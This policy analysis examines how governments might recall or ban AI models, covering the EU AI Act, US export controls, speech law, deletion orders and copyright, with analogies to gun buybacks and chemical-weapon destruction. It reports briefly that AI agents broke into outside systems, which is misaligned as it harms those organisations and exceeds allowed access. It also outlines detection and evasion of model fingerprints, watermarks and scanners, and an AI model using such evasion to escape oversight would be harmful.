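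| US deletion order | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), usually through a settlement | A company that broke consumer protection or privacy law | That the company wrongly obtained or used the training data | The company may have to ask other holders to delete them |
| Copyright claim | The owner of a copied work | Anyone who unlawfully copies or distributes it | That the weights contain a copy of the work | Possibly covered in Germany; not covered under a London ruling |

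### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a recall as any measure that aims to get an AI system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. It defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, which does not affect systems that users already have.

The Act defines a recall by what the measure aims to do, so a developer might comply by telling users to delete their copies, even if few did. Its definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist with a model on a laptop.

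Both definitions cover AI systems, meaning finished products, not the general-purpose models inside them. The European Commission's *Article 93*, which sets out the recall power, applies the words to models without redefining them. It lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly one that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The article sets no separate test for a recall.

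A provider that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a sequence in which the Commission's AI Office first asks for information, then evaluates the model, and only then requests measures. The office can also negotiate with the provider and make the provider's promises legally binding, much as the Commission does in competition cases.

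Article 93 also applies to developers who publish their models for free. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the Act's definition of a provider, which covers models offered "for payment or free of charge". Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the technical documentation required of other providers, unless their model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export rules.

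The power is much weaker against copies. It applies to providers, and a site such as Hugging Face does not become the provider of every model its users upload. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less. National authorities can order hosting sites to remove illegal content under separate rules, but it is unclear whether the weights of a recalled model would count as illegal content.

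A fine may also do little to deter a foreign developer with no European revenue. Models on the European market before August 2, 2025, such as DeepSeek's original R1, have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties.

### What the Commission has done so far

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have asked anyone to withdraw or recall a model. It calls informal talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

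Enforcement of the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models began with requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies on September 1 about safety, security and copyright.

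The Commission first publicly raised the possibility of a recall after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems that summer. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

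Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, probably in part because the models were still being tested, while much of the Act concerns models that a provider has put on the market. Both companies host their leading models, so they could easily carry out a recall. Recalling an open-weight model would be much harder because other people would already have copies.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

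The order that led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 was an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can send such a letter to a single company without consulting the public first. The company then immediately needs a licence for the exports named in the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department had previously used these letters to block chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

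Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal grounds the letter cited. One was a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. That rule fits the order badly because the order covered people from every foreign country and did not explain which intelligence uses the models would serve. The other was a provision for interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

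Two House Democrats and two House Republicans questioned both grounds. In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published, they asked what evidence the department had, whether open-weight models had the same capability, and whether officials had skipped legally required public notice and review by other agencies. Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reports.

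A more basic dispute is whether someone who sends a prompt to a model and gets an answer has received an export at all. American export law covers more than shipments abroad. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be treating as the export:

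| Possible export | Argument for the government | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself | They stay on Anthropic's servers, so this covers only employees who work with them |
| Dangerous answers | The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as hacking tools | The order named whole models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the model | A rival could distil the model from enough answers | Export controls have not traditionally covered software that people use over the internet |

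The Harvard essay argues that the last theory stretches the rules considerably. In 2016 the Commerce Department wrote that potential access to a technology does not alone amount to its release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The essay also compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that people can hardly read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but excludes object code, even though a skilled person can work backwards from object code to source code. By the same reasoning, a model's answers probably shouldn't count as a controlled release just because someone could use them for distillation.

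The House also seems to have doubted that existing law covered remote use. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein points out that the House would hardly have needed this bill if the law already covered them.

These arguments favour Anthropic, but it might still have lost in court. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that judges usually defer to the government on exports. Legion LegalTech sued on June 23 to challenge the order but dropped the lawsuit after access returned, so the case produced no ruling on the question. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, notes that the letter withdrawing the controls gave no criteria for reimposing them and no right to a hearing or appeal.

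Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, according to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. If the bill covered open-weight models without an exception, it could effectively ban publishing the most capable ones, since their developers could not obey a shutdown order.

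### Why export law exempts published weights

American export rules generally do not apply to software released to the public without limits on redistribution. The government could therefore claim that Anthropic needed a licence before letting a foreign student in Boston use Fable 5, while anyone in Beijing could download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

The Commerce Department kept this exemption in its short-lived rule of January 2025. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reasoning that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left room to change the rule later, but a change would do more to stop new releases than to recall old ones.

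The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have used the exemption too, because Fable 5 was so widely available. This argument seems weak, because the public had received the model's answers but not its software. Anthropic also could hardly claim that giving people access counted as publishing the software but not as releasing it.

### Whether weights are speech

An American rule against publishing weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules or orders that block publication in advance.

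The case for giving model weights First Amendment protection starts with Junger v. Daley, a dispute over encryption exports. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in that case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But people don't read model weights to learn what their author thinks. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly serve as instructions for machines. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, although they would still consider limits on open release a prior restraint.

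Other lawyers base their arguments on what a language model produces. An essay in Lawfare argues that such models have a clear claim to count as speech because they are models of human expression. If courts accepted this, a restriction might have to pass strict scrutiny, a test few laws meet. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, defends protection for outputs on the grounds that Americans have a right to receive information from any source and that a company makes editorial choices when it selects training data and sets a model's limits. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that the First Amendment might sometimes protect weights and outputs but does not rule out safety laws in general.

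Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for the weights, while Barthold's fits a hosted chatbot better than a file. But courts can restrict a program even if they accept that it is speech. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), an appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech, yet upheld an order that stopped a website from posting it or linking to copies elsewhere. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A government could use the same reasoning to defend the removal of a model that writes working cyberattacks.

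Vagle thinks lawmakers should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case, for example, the Supreme Court required the censor to prove its case, to hold up a film only briefly before going to court, and to make sure that a judge decided quickly. The June order against Anthropic had no comparable protections.

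### Proposals to ban foreign open models

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China. Its wording was broad enough that it might have covered downloading a model, and the maximum penalty was 20 years in prison. The bill does not appear to have reached a vote. Congress did limit the government's own use, barring DeepSeek's models from Defense Department systems late that year.

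According to an Axios report cited by SiliconANGLE, in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List. SiliconANGLE also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later raised the possibility of sanctions. A listing alone would not have stopped Americans from downloading the developers' models.

Sanctions could forbid Americans from all dealings with a developer. However, the emergency powers law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a law that allowed fines against app stores and hosting companies if they kept distributing TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, mainly because of the danger that China could collect Americans' data. Congress could pass a similar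 law against hosting a particular model, but the government would need another justification, because a model that runs on the user's own computer doesn't have to send any data to China.

In 2026 the companies that opposed a ban largely got their way. In a joint letter published by Microsoft (2026), they conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Tech Policy Press reports that the Trump administration then apparently left open-weight models out of its voluntary safety reviews, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Tech Policy Press suggests requiring every model to comply with American safety rules before it can enter the American market, which would also give the United States leverage in talks with China.

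Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would actually look like and whether a government could implement it. The answer depends on what the law forbids:

| The law forbids | Whom it binds | Effect on existing copies |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Developers within the country's reach | None |
| Hosting weights or selling access to the model | Download sites and cloud companies | Makes them harder to find and large ones harder to run |
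| Possessing or using the weights | Everyone in the country | Makes them illegal, but the police would have to find them |

Only a ban on possession would apply directly to copies in private hands, but it would turn many harmless users into offenders, and enforcing it widely would mean searching people's computers. A ban on hosting would avoid both problems and still stop most people from using the largest models, because they need rented servers to run them.

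Any of these laws would also have to define the forbidden model. A law that banned it by name would miss renamed derivatives, but if the law covered every derivative, a company might not know that a model it used was illegal. A law could instead ban models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities. However, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares rules in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly.

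Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers also raise the effect on digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. If the United States ordered Hugging Face to remove a model, users in other countries would also lose their usual source of it.

### Orders to destroy a model

American regulators have already made companies destroy models because of how the companies obtained the training data. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, first did this in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had misused Facebook data, and developed the approach in three later settlements.

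Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, trained facial recognition on its customers' pictures after misleading them about how it used the technology. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, as well as any models it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

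The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Its 2023 settlement with the FTC banned it from using the technology for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that had received the images to do the same. This went further than the earlier orders, but the other companies were not parties to the settlement, so the FTC depended on Rite Aid to find and persuade them.

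Companies show compliance mainly through written statements. The Everalbum order required the company to swear to its statement under penalty of perjury. The FTC can ask for records and seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation. A company might still keep a hidden backup. The threat of punishment probably works reasonably well against a company whose executives could go to prison, but not against an anonymous uploader.

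The wording of these orders covers derivatives well. The Everalbum order applied to models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, which would include a later version trained from the first. Tracing those versions is harder, because a company may have merged the model with others or used its outputs to train a new one, and its records may not show which products contain something learned from the forbidden data. Once outsiders have the weights, they can make derivatives that the company doesn't know about.

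None of the three companies had published a widely used open-weight model, so this problem did not arise in their cases. The orders were also penalties for misusing data. The FTC would have no grounds to issue one over a dangerous model trained entirely on lawfully obtained data, unless the developer had broken consumer protection law in some other way.

### Whether weights contain copies

In November 2025 a German court and an English court disagreed on whether a model's weights can contain a copy of the works it was trained on. If they can, copyright law might let the owner of a single song or photograph demand that people stop distributing the model.

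GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI because its models had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost word for word in response to simple prompts. On November 11 the Munich Regional Court ruled that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the weights therefore contained copies of them, even though the words were spread across many numbers and could not be read there. It rejected OpenAI's argument that an exception for text and data mining allowed these copies, because the exception covers copying works for analysis, not keeping them in the finished model.

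A week earlier, the High Court in London had mostly rejected the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty had dropped its claim about the training of Stable Diffusion because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file, could be an infringing copy, but found that this model was not one because its weights had never contained or stored Getty's photographs.

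The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts considered different facts and applied different laws. The Munich court had evidence that the models could reproduce particular lyrics, while the London case proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion did not store its training images. An English court might decide differently about a model that had memorised a work. Neither ruling was necessarily final, since OpenAI could appeal in Germany and Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of infringing copies.

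The Munich court's reasoning could apply to copies that the other powers do not cover. If a model's weights contain a song's lyrics, anyone who uploads the weights to another site also copies the lyrics, so GEMA might have a claim against that person as well as the developer. German law also lets copyright owners demand that infringing copies be destroyed and recalled from distributors. GEMA did not need these remedies against OpenAI, which hosts its own models. A court can refuse such a demand if it would be disproportionate, as destroying a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars over nine songs might well be.

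Getty's argument would have had a similar effect in Britain, where the law bars businesses from possessing or distributing a copy that they know or should know is infringing. That rule mostly would not have applied to a private person who kept Stable Diffusion at home.

Even after winning one case, a copyright owner would have to prove that each other defendant's version of the model still contained the memorised work, since compression or further training might have removed it. The owner could also choose not to sue, or could settle for a licence fee and leave the model in circulation.

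## Collecting what people already hold and catching evasion

After a legal order to recall a model, someone would still have to find and destroy the copies. Governments have faced similar tasks with guns, toxic oils and chemical weapons that people still held after supply had stopped.

| Programme | Collected or destroyed | What stayed out | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian gun buyback, 1996–97 | 643,726 guns | Perhaps 160,000 to 970,000 | Payment, an amnesty and control of imports |
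| New Zealand gun buyback, 2019 | 61,332 guns, including some that owners kept after modification | Unknown, possibly almost 180,000 | Payment, an amnesty and a register of one type of gun |
| PCBs (toxic insulating oils) | 3 million tonnes of contaminated material by 2016 | 14 million tonnes | Inventories, deadlines, inspection and foreign aid |
| Chemical weapons, 1997–2023 | 72,304 tonnes, all that treaty members had declared | Undeclared, old and abandoned weapons | Declarations and inspectors at the destruction sites |

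### Gun buybacks

After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, Australia banned self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns. Owners had twelve months to hand in these guns for compensation, without risking prosecution. The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) puts total compensation at about A$304 million, or roughly A$470 per gun. The government paid for it with a one-off increase in a health insurance levy.

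Nobody knows what share of Australia's banned guns were handed in. Reuter and Mouzos's *Australia* (2003) gives a range of 40% to 80%, which would mean owners kept between 160,000 and 970,000. The Parliament of Australia's *National Firearms Amnesty 2017* cites an estimate of 1.5 million prohibited weapons in total, which would make the share about 43%.

Australia had the unusual advantages of no land borders and no domestic gun production, so owners could not easily replace the guns they handed in. But Reuter and Mouzos consider the banned guns a low-risk type, so the number collected is a poor guide to how much violence the scheme prevented. Payment also attracted unexpected weapons. Some owners handed in guns that were already illegal before the ban, and the Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon.

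New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns in April 2019, less than a month after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Police held 605 collection events, where a machine press crushed each gun in three places. The *Auditor-General's overview* projected compensation of about NZ$120 million and administrative costs of up to NZ$35 million, nearly double the amount budgeted for administration.

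By February 2020 owners had handed in 61,332 guns or had them modified to comply with the new law. Police estimates of the original number ranged from 54,910 to 240,000, largely because police had to guess what percentage of the country's rifles were banned types. The lowest estimate was too low, since owners produced more guns than that. If the highest was right, only about a quarter of the guns were handed in or modified.

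Police knew much more about military-style semi-automatics, because owners had needed a special permit for each one. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme*, police records listed 15,037 of these guns. Police had collected 10,009 and were processing another 4,211, which left 817 (about 5%) to trace, some of them probably errors in the records. Police knew from the permits whom to ask, and owners who realized this had a good reason to comply.

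For the other guns, police eventually stopped trying to estimate how many owners had complied. The New Zealand Police's *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty* explains that better estimates would have been expensive and still unreliable, partly because owners could easily convert a legal gun into a banned one by changing a part. Police are instead building a register of all legal guns, which they expect to complete in 2028.

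Australia is running another gun buyback after the shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that owners in New South Wales surrendered 1,949 guns in November and applied to hand in 8,946 more. But only two of the country's eight states and territories have joined the national scheme.

A developer could create something like New Zealand's permit records by verifying the identity of everyone who downloads a model. Meta had a list of approved users for LLaMA, but it was of little use once someone leaked the weights. Paying people to hand over their copies would work even worse because, unlike someone who sells a gun to the police, they could keep a copy and make a thousand more to sell.

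### PCBs and the 2028 deadline

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are fire-resistant oils that manufacturers used mainly in electrical equipment such as transformers. They build up in animals and people and can harm the nervous and immune systems. Western countries began restricting them in the 1970s, but a transformer can last for decades.

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, set targets to take equipment containing PCBs out of use by 2025 and to manage the waste safely by 2028. Members need only "make determined efforts" to meet these targets, as Harte (2025) notes in *Environmentally sound management of remaining PCBs*.

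Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues (2022), in *Persistent Problem*, estimate that factories made about 1.3 million tonnes of pure PCBs, which became 17 million tonnes of contaminated material as people diluted the oils or let them mix with other substances. UNEP's *What are PCBs?* reports that countries had eliminated 3 million tonnes by 2016, at about 200,000 tonnes a year. At that rate, eliminating the remaining 14 million tonnes would take another 70 years. Meeting the 2028 target would have required eliminating about 1 million tonnes a year.

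In April 2025 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that both goals seemed out of reach, with only 30% of countries on track. More recent global figures are hard to find because most governments report late or not at all. In mid-July 2026, six weeks before the deadline, 10 national reports were complete and 176 were still to come, according to the Stockholm Convention's *News Features*.

A few places have nevertheless removed almost everything they knew about. Toronto's stock of pure PCBs fell from about 424 tonnes in 2006 to 0.8 tonnes in 2016. Canada set firm deadlines in 2008 and sent inspectors to check that owners met them. Czechia cut its stock from about 460 tonnes to 3 tonnes by removing the most concentrated oils first. One electricity company held most of what remained.

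The United States, which has not ratified the treaty or set a deadline, reduced its recorded stock of pure PCBs by only about 3% in roughly fifteen years. Even this figure is doubtful, because the official register listed 20,130 transformers between 1998 and 2018, but Americans disposed of more than 180,000 over the same period. Owners report their own equipment, and the government does little to check.

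Some owners elsewhere have evaded the rules. Melymuk and colleagues describe people in Malawi who poured the contents of suspect equipment onto the ground before anyone could test it. They also describe transformer shops in the Dominican Republic that diluted the oil to get below the legal limit and sold what they had removed to illegal foundries.

Safe disposal is also expensive. International projects have averaged about $5,000 per tonne of waste. According to the BRS Secretariat's *Global Environment Facility approves landmark USD 206.8 million programme to eliminate PCBs* (2024), a newer programme aims to eliminate about 8,750 tons in six African countries. That would be roughly $23,600 per ton, although the money also pays for new transformers. Deleting a file costs nothing, so cost would not limit a recall of models in the same way.

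Czechia's approach could work for the largest models, and a government could start with the companies that run them for customers. But a model, unlike an electrical transformer, can be copied, so an inspector who finds one can't assume that it isn't also somewhere else.

### Chemical weapons and their inspectors

On July 7, 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last chemical weapons declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW, which enforces the treaty, had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since 1997 (OPCW, 2023). VOA quotes it as saying that this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

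Governments first declared their chemical weapons. Inspectors then checked the stockpiles against the declarations and watched the destruction. Only eight governments had declared stockpiles, and each needed guarded stores and special plants to destroy them safely. This made the work easy to monitor but slow, and the United States took more than 30 years to finish.

The achievement covers only the stockpiles governments declared. Four countries remain outside the treaty, and SpaceWar reports suspicions that some states have kept secret reserves. Syria shows that this can happen. International teams removed its declared stockpile by 2014, but in 2017 investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin that April.

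A treaty could copy this system for a model that only a few governments or companies held. Inspectors could watch them erase their machines, and a method called proof of secure erasure could confirm the result. The inspector sends enough random data to fill a device's memory and then asks for it back. A device that returns all of it correctly has no room left for the old file. But the method can't detect a copy on another drive, and even Kimi K3's weights, at 4 bits per parameter, would fit on a portable drive the size of a phone.

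### CFC banks and the return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol ended the production of CFCs but did not require anyone to collect what people had already bought. CFC-11 stayed in the tiny bubbles of insulating foam in buildings and refrigerators. Scientists call this stock a bank. It leaks slowly for decades, and faster when people demolish the building or shred the refrigerator.

Estimates for around 2010 put the CFC-11 bank at well over a million tonnes. A bank of 1.4 million tonnes that leaked 4% a year would emit 56,000 tonnes annually, even if no factory produced more. Governments could have reduced these emissions by paying people to recover old foam, but recovery is expensive because the gas is spread thinly through millions of walls and appliances.

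Because the bank leaks, emissions after the ban were no proof of cheating. Scientists had to work out whether there were more than the bank could explain. They can estimate global emissions from measurements of clean air at remote sites:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount that breaks down

Suppose the air holds 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 2% of it, or 110,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by only 55,000 tonnes in a year, sources on the ground must have released 55,000 tonnes that year.

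Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in air circulation might have accounted for up to half of the apparent rise. But CFC-11 was reaching Hawaii along with other industrial pollutants in a pattern that suggested a source in eastern Asia, and the team concluded that someone was probably making it again.

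Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed down the source using stations in South Korea and Japan, which were close enough to record pulses of polluted air. They traced these pulses back with wind models. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from places with no station nearby.

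Air measurements could trace the emissions to a region but not to a factory. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and several openly told its investigators that they used CFC-11. Chinese authorities then inspected foam makers and closed some illegal production sites. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average before the rise. But the illegal production had lasted for years, and much of the gas went into foam that will leak it for decades.

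This evasion was detected because making and using CFC-11 inevitably releases some of it into the atmosphere. A few stations could therefore monitor half a continent without anyone having to enter private property. Running a model at home releases nothing comparable.

### Why 99.9% is not enough

Destroying 99.9% of a 100,000-tonne stock of a chemical removes about 99.9% of the harm it could have done, but deleting 99.9% of 100,000 copies of a model leaves 100 copies, any one of which can be used to replace the rest. If everyone with a copy gave one to a new person each day, there would be 102,400 copies after ten days (100 × 2^10).

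Most people who still had a copy might not want to share it. Some would have forgotten the file on an old drive, and others would fear prosecution. But if each of the 100 people had only a 1% chance of uploading the model, independently of the others, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of them did (1 − 0.99^100).

A recall would have to be almost perfect to leave no copies. If each of 100,000 copies had the same independent chance of surviving, that chance would have to be below about 0.0007% for the recall to have even odds of destroying them all. By comparison, New Zealand's police had yet to trace about 5% of the guns on their best register.

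These calculations assume that a single copy matters as much as 100,000, which is true for the model's availability but not for how much it is used. An incomplete recall could still reduce casual use if hosting sites kept blocking new uploads, but the effect would last only as long as the blocking, whereas a destroyed gun stays destroyed even if enforcement later stops.

### Signs that someone is running a forbidden model

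Investigators could look for several kinds of evidence, most of which work only when a company runs the model for other people.

| Evidence | A company selling access | A private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | Good evidence, if investigators have their own copy to compare | None, because outsiders can't send questions |
| Patterns in published text or images | Supports other evidence | Suggests which model someone used, but not who or where |
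| Electricity use | Shows that chips are busy, but not with what | Useless for a small model |
| Chip sales and rental records | Show who could run a large model | Useless for a model that fits on a laptop |

The most promising method is to send the same questions many times to a suspect service and to a reference copy of the forbidden model, then compare the two sets of answers with a statistical test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether companies were serving the models they advertised. Of 31 services that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights.

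A company could disguise a forbidden model by fine-tuning it or adding hidden instructions, which would change its answers. A developer can make this harder by training a secret response into the model before release, such as a fixed reply to a meaningless phrase. Some of these fingerprints survive further training, but they can't help identify models already in circulation without them.

Published text also contains clues about which model wrote it, since models differ in word choice and formatting. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that could tell which of five chatbots had written a text about 97% of the time. Real investigations would be harder because they would have to distinguish hundreds of models as well as human writers.

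Even 97% accuracy would not be enough to find text from a rarely used model on the internet. Suppose a million texts include 1,000 from the forbidden model, and the classifier mislabels 3% of each kind. It would correctly flag 970 texts and wrongly flag almost 30,000 others, so only about 3% of the flagged texts would come from the model. Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that a developer adds to outputs, can produce far fewer false alarms, but people who run a model themselves can usually switch the watermark off or train it away.

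Electricity use might reveal a large private installation. A server with eight H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the three servers needed for Kimi K3 could draw 30, about as much as 25 average American homes. This would stand out in a flat but not in an office block or factory. The power draw would also look the same whether the servers were running a forbidden model or a permitted one. A laptop running a small model uses no more power than one running a video game. Proposals to monitor chips after their sale would also miss small models on laptops, since they cover only data-centre chips.

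### Searching private machines

To find private copies, the authorities could send police to search people's computers or require every device to run software that scans its files. Both would intrude on large numbers of people who had done nothing harmful.

American courts have already limited much milder methods. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), federal agents pointed a heat camera at a house in Oregon to detect lamps for growing cannabis. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search and generally required a warrant, even though the agents stayed outside. To get a warrant, police need specific grounds to suspect that they will find evidence in a particular place. The fact that someone once downloaded a model that was legal at the time would be weak grounds, because they might have deleted it since.

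The main objection to automatic scanning is that it would search people who aren't suspected of anything. In 2021 Apple announced software that would check photos on iPhones against a list of known child abuse images before users uploaded them to its cloud service. Security researchers warned that governments could demand that Apple add other material to the list, such as political images. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Far more people agree that child abuse images should be illegal than that an AI model should be, so a scanner for model weights would probably meet even more resistance.

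The scanner would also be easy to evade. Like the hash checks on hosting sites, a scanner for exact copies would miss modified ones, and a looser scanner would flag legal models too. Users could also encrypt the file or keep it on a computer that never goes online. People who planned to misuse the model would have the most reason to do this, so the scanner would mostly catch people who had forgotten the file or did not know about the ban.

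In the earlier example of 100,000 users of whom 100 cause serious harm, police who searched everyone would search 999 harmless people for each harmful one. They would still miss any copies that the harmful users had hidden elsewhere. A government that could carry out such searches could also use them to look for banned books or the names of a journalist's sources.

A ban on possession could do some good without mass searches. Police who already had a warrant to search a suspected hacker's computer could seize the model and add a charge. An amnesty would let companies and researchers delete their copies without fear of punishment. Rewards for informants could expose a company that secretly kept using the model, since several employees would probably know. These measures would probably not catch a careful person who used the model alone.

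## Suppressing AI tools that make nude images of real people

Governments and companies are already trying to withdraw a widespread AI capability to make realistic nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. Tools built for this are called nudifiers. A European Union ban on supplying them took effect on December 2, 2026. That morning, nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

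These tools harm people one victim at a time, so even a measure that stops only some users protects someone.

### Where people get the tools

Most users probably go to a website or app, upload a photograph and get an altered one back. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 such websites in March 2026. Together they had about 40 million visitors a month, although someone who used two sites would count twice. Most give away a few images and then charge for more, sometimes as little as $1 each. Many share hosting and branding, which suggests that a smaller number of operators run them.

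General chatbots and image editors can also produce these images if their safeguards fail. Their providers have other products to sell and can block the function without closing the service.

The third source is open-weight image models, such as Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux, which people run on their own computers. Users share add-ons, which are small files of extra weights that let these models reproduce a particular person's likeness.

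Many websites also depend on open-weight models, so closing one website leaves its model available for others to use in new ones. Mantzarlis found that at least two of the ten largest websites sent users' photographs to a model labelled as Alibaba's Qwen.

### Counting the add-ons

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured the supply of add-ons and similar model variants before the main host banned them. It covered every model on the image-model site Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check showed that almost all of these models imitated identifiable people. By the end of 2024, 34,439 models had the tag, and they had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022.

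The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads. Based on names and descriptions, they labelled 2,081 as imitations of real people, of whom 96% were women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these and Hugging Face hosted 197. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images.

The figure of almost 35,000 is not a count of models made for pornography. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the Civitai models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude". But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to omit such tags, and a model without them might still produce nude images. The study also could not count privately shared models.

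Not all the targets were famous. One person whom a model imitated had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

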